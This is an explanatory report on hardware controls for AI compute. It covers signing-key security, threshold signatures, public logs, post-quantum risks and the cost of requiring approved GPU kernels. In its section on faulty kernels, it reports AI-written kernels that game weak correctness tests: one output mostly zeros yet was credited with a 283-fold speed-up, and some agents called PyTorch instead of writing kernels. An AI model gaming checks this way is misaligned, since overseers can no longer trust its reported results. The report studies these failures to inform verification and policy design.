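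If a chip only reports on its work, someone with a stolen key could produce false reports but couldn't stop anyone from using the chip. Binding rules, the optional part of the proposal, give the key holder much more control. In one version, a chip must install a firmware update every three months or stop working. Frequent updates would fix flaws and deliver new rules, but whoever signs them could shut down every chip by refusing to sign for a few months.

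To counter political leverage, the paper proposes requiring agreement from several states. It also suggests irrevocably allowing some workloads, which would limit the harm from a later dispute. Neither measure would help if states never agreed on the first set of rules.

Rohlf (2024), a sceptic of such controls, compares them to the copy protection on films and games. He expects hostile states to find any flaw, and to target source code and the engineers who write it. He judges a control mainly by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If an attacker must dismantle each chip to extract a unique secret, unlocking 100,000 chips could cost nearly 100,000 times as much as unlocking one. A general software flaw would unlock all of them for about the cost of unlocking one. A stolen signing key would have the same effect, unless different chips trust different keys.

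Rohlf also points out that controls do nothing if an adversary can get enough chips that lack them. This weakens the case for restrictions more than the case for signatures, because an operator can still benefit from signing its own code. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an authority could protect its keys better than companies have so far.

### Hardware key stores

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates and stores a private key and signs data with it at the request of other computers, which cannot read the key. Keeping signing keys in HSMs would have made it much harder for attackers to copy them from the networks of NVIDIA and MSI. Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs.

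An intruder who controls the computer that sends requests can still obtain signatures. But the damage is easier to contain, because the intruder can no longer sign once the authority cuts off access, and the HSM can count its signatures. If the count reaches 412 in a month when the authority approved only 409 kernels, staff know something is wrong.

Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places in case a fire or an attacker destroys the key, though each backup gives thieves another copy to steal. Using a different licensing key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a theft. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would expose 5% of the chips, as long as the authority did not keep all 20 keys in the same HSM.

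### Three signatures out of five

A *threshold* scheme requires several parties to approve each signature. Suppose five bodies jointly approve firmware for an accelerator: the chip's vendor, two governments, an international agency and a university laboratory. Each has its own private key, and the chip contains all five public keys. A release would go as follows:

1. The vendor gives the other four the source code and the finished firmware.
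2. Each body compiles the source itself and confirms that its hash matches the vendor's firmware.
3. Each body that approves signs the hash, the version number and the chip model.
4. The chip counts valid signatures from different keys and accepts the firmware if there are at least three.

The chip installs the update if the vendor, the university and one government sign it. A thief with the vendor's and the university's keys can produce only two signatures, so the chip rejects the thief's firmware.

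The threshold also determines how easily the group can be blocked from signing. The table is based on the assumptions that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost in a year, and that these events are independent for each key.

| Scheme | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the group cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |
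| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The real risks would be higher if the five bodies used the same model of HSM, since one flaw could then expose every key.

The bodies could also divide a single key between them, so that the chip has only one signature to check. Secret sharing does this with a curve. Suppose the key is 42. A computer picks the curve

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 10*x* + 5*x*²

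and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 101. The five shares are *f*(1) = 57, *f*(2) = 82, *f*(3) = 16, *f*(4) = 61 and *f*(5) = 15. Any three points determine the curve, and so the key. From the first three shares,

3 × 57 − 3 × 82 + 16 = −59,

and adding 101 gives 42. Two shares reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both points. Real keys are far larger numbers. Reassembling the key would also put it back in one place, so in a threshold signature each holder uses its share to compute a part of the signature, and software combines the parts.

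Three-of-five signing leaves several dangers:

- **Three signers can agree to misuse their keys.** A government could also compel them. If the vendor, the university and one regulator are in the same country, that country's government might control three signatures.
- **All five can make the same mistake.** If they skip step 2 and sign whatever hash the vendor sends, an intruder in the vendor's build system can get five genuine signatures on malicious firmware.
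- **Approved firmware can contain a flaw.** An owner who discovers it does not need a signature to exploit it.
- **Three signers can block every update,** including an urgent security fix.

Human approval is also too slow for some tasks. Five organisations could review a firmware release a few times a year, but not every licence for Petrie's off-switches. To sign those licences, they would have to agree on the rules in advance and run automatic signing servers.

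### Public logs of signatures

A public log can make a stolen key hard to use in secret, though it cannot prevent the theft. The authority would enter every signature in a log like the one Cosign uses, and the chip would refuse any signature without proof that the log contains it. A thief would then have to publish each forged signature before using it, and the authority could spot the forgery by comparing the log with its own records.

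The proof is small if the log is a Merkle tree, like the one dm-verity uses for disks. For a log of a million signatures, the chip needs about 20 hashes to connect one entry to the root. At 48 bytes each, these take up about 960 bytes.

The log's operator could cheat by giving the chip a root that includes the forgery and the public a root that does not. To prevent this, independent organisations called *witnesses* can check that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one, then sign its root. The chip would require signatures from several witnesses. The witnesses' keys would also need protection, but the thief would need to steal those as well.

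Even an accurate log protects only if someone reads it, and by then the forged code may have run. Laboratories may also object to publishing how often they change their kernels. Logging only hashes would hide the code, but outsiders could not then judge what the authority had approved.

### Short-lived certificates, revocation and rollback protection

If a certificate for a working key lasts 30 days, a thief can use the key for at most 30 days, as long as the chip enforces the expiry date. One of NVIDIA's stolen certificates had expired almost eight years before the theft but was still useful because Windows made an exception for old drivers. Accelerator makers would face similar pressure to allow exceptions, since a laboratory may want to run a kernel whose author no longer maintains it.

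The chip could get a date that its owner cannot falsify by sending a random number to a time server, which would return the number with the date and a signature. A laboratory without a network connection would need another way to exchange these messages. The operator of the time server would also gain some power to stop the chips.

Revocation should take effect sooner than expiry, but only if the chip receives the notice. ThreatDown notes that only the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, so a victim of theft may first have to persuade another organisation to act. Microsoft distributes a blocklist of malicious drivers in Windows updates, but according to Sophos, it adds a driver only after someone notices and reports it. Compulsory firmware updates would bring the notice to every working accelerator within three months, but would also bring the leverage described earlier.

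Once the update arrives, rollback protection stops the owner from returning to the old firmware. But a thief with the firmware key could exploit this protection by signing an update that raises the chip's minimum version number to its highest possible value. The chip would then reject all the vendor's genuine updates. Letting each update raise the number by only one would slow this attack but not stop it.

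Replacing a stolen root key is harder because its public half may be part of the silicon. Petrie's design fixes the key in the circuits to prevent anyone from configuring the chip with the wrong one. A manufacturer could instead include four root keys, each with a fuse to disable it. The authority would lock the three spare private keys away in separate places and use them only after a theft. Once it had used up all four, it could not replace the root key again on chips already sold.

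### When the algorithm itself weakens

All these safeguards assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers.

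The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the announcement is not evidence that any particular accelerator's signature check is unsafe. But an algorithm can weaken years after engineers build it into products. Both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They can make the switch largely in software, but nobody can update an accelerator's boot ROM.

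If someone broke the signature algorithm in a boot ROM, HSMs and threshold schemes would no longer protect the chip, because the attacker could forge all five signatures from the public keys alone. The vendor could not reliably repair the chip with an update, because the boot ROM would still use the broken algorithm to check updates and would also accept ones the attacker had signed.

The vendor therefore has to include a second signature algorithm before selling the chip. If the first algorithm weakens, an update can blow a fuse that disables it, but the update must arrive before anyone can forge signatures. An owner who wants to escape a restriction could refuse the update and wait until forgery becomes possible.

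On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of US national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about devices they cannot patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

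R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) lists what the switch to post-quantum cryptography requires besides choosing an algorithm: new certificate authorities, reissued certificates, newly signed software and firmware updates. Some of these steps have to happen in order, and together they will take months to years. A chip whose design began in 2027 might still be in use in the mid-2030s, so its designers have to predict which algorithms will be safe then.

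Choosing a post-quantum algorithm still leaves uncertainty. ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems that scales much better than earlier attacks. The companies say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA, which some systems already use to sign software.

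The attack is very far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the switch, using the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace an algorithm.

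CIRG also encourages combining algorithms based on different mathematics. If a chip requires a valid signature from each of two algorithms, an attacker has to break both. Accepting either signature is convenient during a changeover, but it lets an attacker get in by breaking only the weaker algorithm.

Hash-based signatures are another option for firmware. Their security depends only on a hash function, which the chip needs anyway. In LMS, one standard type, each key is a large set of one-time keys, and using the same one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A vendor that signs a few releases a year can keep track of which ones it has used, but it has to be careful with backups, because signing from a restored copy might reuse a one-time key.

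Some of the off-switch blocks in Petrie's design would use no public-key algorithm. In one version, the authority and each block would share a secret 256-bit key, which the authority would use to encrypt the block's random number. This would protect against a break in public-key cryptography, but the authority would have to store a separate secret for every block. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, the secrets would fill about 320 gigabytes, and a thief who copied them could unlock those blocks on every chip.

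## Estimating what signed kernels would cost AI research

Even if an authority kept its signing keys safe, researchers would have to wait for its signatures. How much this slows their work depends on how often they run code that nobody has approved yet. They may do this hundreds of times a day, because compilers, tuning programs and AI systems generate most new GPU binaries automatically.

### How researchers produce kernels

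The easiest way to get a kernel is to let a framework such as PyTorch call one that NVIDIA or another supplier has already optimised. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that, on A100 GPUs, such kernels took up 86% of the running time for inference with a 70-billion-parameter model and 64% for training a 14-billion-parameter model.

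A fairly short list of source kernels could cover most published models. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks 47 model designs into 337 kernels and larger building blocks, then uses these to rebuild 472 of the 499 designs in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used open-source library. Only five designs needed a new operation. But running 11 of the models produced about 87,700 different combinations of operation and data shape, and some shapes need their own binary.

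PyTorch can also compile a model automatically, merging neighbouring operations and generating Triton kernels for the result. *Optimus* (2026) describes a model that took over 4,000 seconds to compile, partly because the compiler generated so many small kernels. People who run such models already wait an hour or more at the start of a job, so a few more minutes to sign the kernels would make little difference.

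Researchers with an unusual idea write their own kernels in CUDA or Triton. *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes how an engineer writes a kernel, compiles it, launches it on a GPU, and checks its results and speed. CUDA kernels often compile when the program imports them, and Triton kernels when it first calls them, so each attempt runs a binary compiled within the last few minutes. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the company has more than 8,000 Triton kernels and that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip.

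Tuning produces the most binaries. As *Trident* (2026) explains, Triton runs every candidate version of a kernel before keeping the fastest, so the slower ones would need signatures too.

Helion, PyTorch's language for writing kernels, shows how large these searches can be. Even a simple normalisation kernel has more than 10¹⁶ possible combinations of settings, according to PyTorch's *Accelerating Autotuning in Helion with Bayesian Optimization*. A typical tuning session tried thousands of them and took over ten minutes, and users complained about the wait. PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* reports that, in tests on B200 GPUs, a later version tried about 546 combinations per kernel in 261 seconds. When a language model suggested the settings, the tuner needed only about 55 attempts and 39 seconds, and its kernels were about 1% slower on average.

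### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems that write kernels also work by trial and error. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose eight kernels per round, other language models screen them, and the four most promising run on a GPU. *KernelEvolve* can go through hundreds or thousands of steps for one kernel, and Meta says the system has cut development time from weeks to hours.

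In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's system worked for seven days without human help to speed up attention on a B200. It explored over 500 approaches and kept 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source alternative. Adapting it to a related form of attention took another 30 minutes.

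The share of correct kernels depends heavily on the AI model and the test. Agarwal and colleagues tested models on 56 single-operation tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them, compared with 30.4% for the best open-weight model they tried. Separate checks confirmed that 22 of GPT-5.6's kernels were faster than PyTorch's, by a median factor of 1.235. *KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for 160 operations on each of three types of chip.

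Real workloads are harder for AI agents. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six agents on tasks built from recordings of Alibaba's inference clusters, which have over 10,000 accelerators. The best agent reached 10.7% of the speed the hardware allows, on a score weighted towards the operations that took the most time. Some agents also passed by calling PyTorch instead of writing a kernel. An agent given a better search method and a library of expert knowledge then beat Alibaba's own kernels on two attention tasks. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma et al., 2026) likewise found that agents produced faster kernels with expert guidance than alone.

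Speeding up individual kernels speeds up the whole model by much less. In tests by Oliaro and colleagues, agents made individual kernels 1.6 to 6.6 times faster, but the models that used them ran at most 1.25 times faster. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels worked correctly in a complete model without changes.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate a realistic gain of about 1.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model, because most of its time goes to kernels that experts have already optimised. For a recommendation model, they estimate 8.6%. A rule against new kernels would therefore hurt developers of standard language models less than developers of recommendation systems. These figures come from AI models that newer ones may already have surpassed.

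### Faulty kernels that pass automated tests

An approval body could not review thousands of kernels by hand, so it would rely on automated tests. The usual test runs a kernel on a few random inputs of the same size, and the kernel passes if its output is close to that of a trusted reference.

One KernelBench task shows how this can fail. Softmax turns each row of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each row in this task contains 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. At the precision that Agarwal and colleagues used, the test accepts any answer within 0.01 of the correct one, so an output of all zeros passes. One AI-written kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and got credit for running 283 times faster than normal. Four of the 60 tasks they examined had this weakness.

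*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) demonstrates a better test, which varies the size and content of the input and compares the output with a high-precision calculation. The test caught all nine kernels with planted faults and passed all 15 correct ones. The sample was small, and the faults were of known types.

A larger study suggests that many accepted kernels have faults. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied stricter tests to 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had recorded as working, and found at least one violation in 62.1%. To address the objection that their rounding tolerances were too tight, they also counted failures that did not depend on a tolerance, which affected 39.5% of the kernels.

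In most of that 39.5%, the kernel returned an ordinary number where the correct answer was infinity or "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as 0 divided by 0. Engineers use these values to notice that a training run has gone wrong, so hiding them can do damage. But many kernels never receive inputs that produce these values. Without the test for them, the share falls to 8.7%.

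*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated validators on 716 kernels and compared their verdicts with a more thorough audit. Of the accepted kernels on which the audit reached a decision, 52% to 67% failed. Most of these used an existing library for their main calculation, which the study's rules prohibited. Wrong outputs were less common, occurring in 4% to 10% of accepted kernels in the two main collections.

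A validator that checks only the output cannot detect which other code a kernel's program launches. An approval body would need to know that, even though calling a library is not dangerous in itself. The validators also rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit, so honest researchers would have to appeal or resubmit.

Stricter testing leaves more work for people because it approves fewer kernels. Li and colleagues used their audit to seek an acceptable kernel for each of 232 tasks. It found one for only 62 tasks (27%), and human reviewers judged at most two of those 62 kernels unsafe. The six existing validators selected a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those kernels were unsafe.

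Approval bodies might also use AI reviewers. In tests by Lange and colleagues, language models identified faulty kernels with 73% to 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better. None of these studies measured how well a validator resists a developer who knows the tests and is trying to pass them. The studies also test whether a kernel calculates correctly, and a kernel for training a banned model can pass that test.

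### A cost estimate

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each with a server of eight GPUs that run only signed kernels. Only one of the inputs below is a measurement.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New source kernels per researcher per working day | 1 | Assumed |
| New binaries per source kernel | 546 | Measured by PyTorch for one tuning session |
| Share of new kernels already approved, for example for a colleague | 50% | Assumed |
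| Working days per year | 250 | Assumed |
| Cost of a server | $24 an hour, or $3 per GPU | Assumed |
| Share of the wait when the server is idle | 100% for automatic signing, 20% for human review | Assumed |
| Human review of a source kernel | 1 hour at $150 | Assumed |

With these inputs, each researcher loads 546 new binaries a day. On average, 273 of them lack approval, which comes to 27,300 a day across the laboratory. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 570 full-time reviewers. The estimate therefore assumes that a reviewer reads each kernel's source code once and approves all its variants together. That leaves 50 source kernels a day, which would take six or seven reviewers.

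Automatic signing adds a delay to every round of tuning, because the tuner chooses each round of variants from the results of the previous one. If a session has 20 rounds and the signing service takes five seconds per round, signing adds 100 seconds, so the session takes 361 seconds instead of 261.

For each researcher, the yearly cost is

125 × (hours of waiting × share idle × $24 + cost of review),

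where 125 is the number of source kernels that need approval in a year. The last column compares this with the server's yearly cost of $210,240.

| Approval | Idle server time per year | Idle cost | Review cost | Total as a share of server cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 100 seconds | 3.5 hours | $83 | None assumed | 0.04% |
| Human review in a day | 600 hours | $14,400 | $18,750 | 16% |
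| Human review in a week | 4,200 hours | $100,800 | $18,750 | 57% |

The one-week figure is somewhat too high because it counts overlapping waits separately. But the table leaves out the researcher's own lost time, which might cost more than the idle GPUs. The estimate of an hour per review may also be too low. Petrie and Aarne warn that manual audits could take skilled engineers a long time, especially when developers use very different designs.

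The share of kernels already approved matters about as much as the speed of review. If that share rose from 50% to 90%, the loss to research would fall to 3% if review took a day and 11% if it took a week. A laboratory that mostly uses standard models might reach 90%, but one that studies new kinds of attention probably would not.

For their own hardware scheme, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. They call these figures a "rough guess", and nobody has measured them. By this standard, automatic signing would be acceptable to almost anyone. Review in a day would need high-level support in the original example, but at 90% a regulatory requirement could be enough. Review in a week would exceed even the 20% limit in the original example.

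Automatic signing is this cheap only if the service checks very little. It could still check every variant for memory safety, which took Honeycomb no more than about 30 milliseconds per kernel. Thorough tests of the output take much longer. Li and colleagues roughly estimate 7.5 minutes for their audit and 77 seconds for a weaker check, based on when their software saved results. At 7.5 minutes each, testing all 546 variants would use 68 GPU-hours and cost about $205. It would be more practical to check every variant lightly and test only the winner thoroughly.

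Slow review would delay AI systems most, because they make so many attempts one after another. NVIDIA's seven-day search explored a new direction about every 20 minutes, or about 500 in total. The search would have taken about 500 days if each direction had needed a day's review, and almost ten years if each had needed a week's.

Large training runs use few new kernels, but a single delay can be expensive. If a fault stopped a run on 10,000 GPUs, each day of waiting for an approved replacement would cost $720,000 at the assumed price. Delaying an optional improvement would cost less. The new normalisation kernel in the *Beam Model Technical Report* shortened each training step by 10%, so waiting a week for its approval would waste about $500,000 of computing time on the same cluster.

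### Performance, secrets, small laboratories and security fixes

Researchers who used only approved kernels would avoid the delay but lose some speed. Attention accounts for 36% of weighted GPU time in the recordings from Alibaba. If the approved list contained FlashAttention-4 but not NVIDIA's AI-written kernel, the 10.5% difference in attention speed would make the whole workload take about 3.8% longer. With cuDNN's kernel on the list, the loss would be about 1.3%. Both figures are illustrative because they combine the best results on one GPU with a workload from other GPUs.

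The loss can be far greater for a new model design. Shah and Shrestha describe a compilation fault that prevented the fast training kernel for Mamba-3, an alternative to the transformer, from running on Blackwell GPUs at its normal settings. Users reported that the fallback was 38.7 times slower. Researchers could be left with a similarly slow fallback while they wait for approval of a new design's first fast kernel. *KernelEvolve* reports that a single missing operation at Meta can force part of a model onto separate servers or delay the model's launch. In one example, moving data preparation to other servers raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

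The harm from disclosing source code is harder to estimate. A kernel's source code can reveal a new model design, its number formats and its most effective optimisations months before publication. Companies guard even less sensitive information. The Alibaba study, for example, refers to one accelerator only as "XPU-A". Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on the developer's own site could review the code, so that no details leave the site. This would protect the secrets, but the approval would be only as reliable as the AI reviewer.

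Approval would also favour large laboratories. If each laboratory needed one person to prepare submissions, at an assumed $200,000 a year, that salary would equal about 1% of the server costs of the 100-person laboratory, but 19% of those of a laboratory with five researchers. A small group also has fewer colleagues to share approved kernels with it, and may not be able to keep its GPUs busy during a review.

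Security fixes would have to wait in the same queue. If someone found a buffer overflow in a widely used kernel, the authority could revoke the kernel immediately and stop all work that depends on it, or let the faulty version run until it had reviewed the replacement. An emergency procedure could sign the fix first and review it later, but dishonest developers would describe their kernels as urgent fixes. A compiler fix could change every kernel's binary, so the authority would need a way to approve the new binaries automatically after reviewing the fix.

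### Designs that cost less

All four designs below reduce the number of kernels that need outside approval before they run. The costs are estimated for the researchers in the example.

| Design | Cost to researchers | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-signing with logs | About the same as automatic signing, plus audits | Nobody outside can stop a forbidden kernel before it runs |
| Exemption below a cluster size | None, since each researcher uses one server | Small forbidden runs, and large ones split among many clusters |
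| Development mode at reduced speed | Slower and less accurate tuning | Slow training with unapproved code |
| Approval only for the largest runs | None, until an idea goes into a large run | Everything below the threshold |

**Self-signing with logs.** The laboratory signs its own kernels, and an attested loader records each one. The laboratory keeps a copy of every binary for inspectors. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, a year's new binaries for all 100 researchers would fill only about 1.4 terabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting secrets by keeping such logs on site unless an incident requires an inspection, or by releasing them to regulators after a delay. A six-month delay would make the logs less useful to competitors, but a forbidden model could be in use for months before anyone checked. This design suits rules enforced by later penalties, but it is much weaker when the harm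 from one forbidden model would be irreversible.

**Exemption below a cluster size.** Chips would accept unsigned kernels while connected to at most, say, 63 others. To enforce this, each device could request permission from an outside system before exchanging data with other devices, as in a protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe for encrypted clusters. University groups and most kernel developers would then need no approval.

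The exemption would still allow a good deal of training. At 40% of their peak speed, 64 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They could train an existing model for another 10²² operations in four and a half days, which may be enough to teach it something dangerous. Someone with 100 exempt clusters could also train one larger model across them, with the clusters exchanging updates only rarely. To prevent this, the authority would have to identify clusters with a common owner and limit traffic between them, and it might still miss clusters held under different names.

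**Development mode at reduced speed.** The chip runs unsigned kernels at a tenth of its normal speed and approved ones at full speed. This suits a researcher who is only checking whether a kernel gives the right answer. It is much less useful for tuning, because the fastest variant on a slowed chip may not be the fastest on a normal one. Even small changes in clock speed can distort timing comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew a real speed-up because their timing program had let the GPU's clocks drop between tests.

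A chip could instead run unsigned code at full speed for ten minutes in every hour, which is long enough for two of the tuning sessions that PyTorch measured. But a developer could save an unapproved training run when the ten minutes end and resume it in the next hour, so 600 GPUs would do about as much work as 100 unrestricted ones. Both versions would make a large forbidden run much more expensive, but neither would stop a developer with enough chips.

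**Approval could be required only for runs above a size threshold.** Researchers could experiment freely below it. By the time a laboratory submits kernels for a larger run, it has usually chosen its model design and finished most of its tuning, so reviewers would receive a short list of kernels with a clear purpose. A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs would cost $64.8 million at the assumed price. Leaving the cluster idle during a week-long review would add $5 million, or 8%, though other work could fill most of that week.

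The authority would also have to decide in advance how to treat changes during the run. It could let the laboratory switch between approved variants automatically and require a quick review for anything else. This design gives no assurance about smaller runs, inference or work that a developer has split up to stay below the threshold. It also requires an independent way to detect large runs, such as the compute accounting or power measurements described earlier.

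The best approach is probably to require prior approval for the largest runs and allow self-signing with logs for everything else. Most researchers would lose only a few minutes a day, and inspectors could still examine the smaller experiments that preceded a suspicious large run. Rules against dangerous small runs would have to be enforced another way, such as by controlling who may obtain a capable model to modify.
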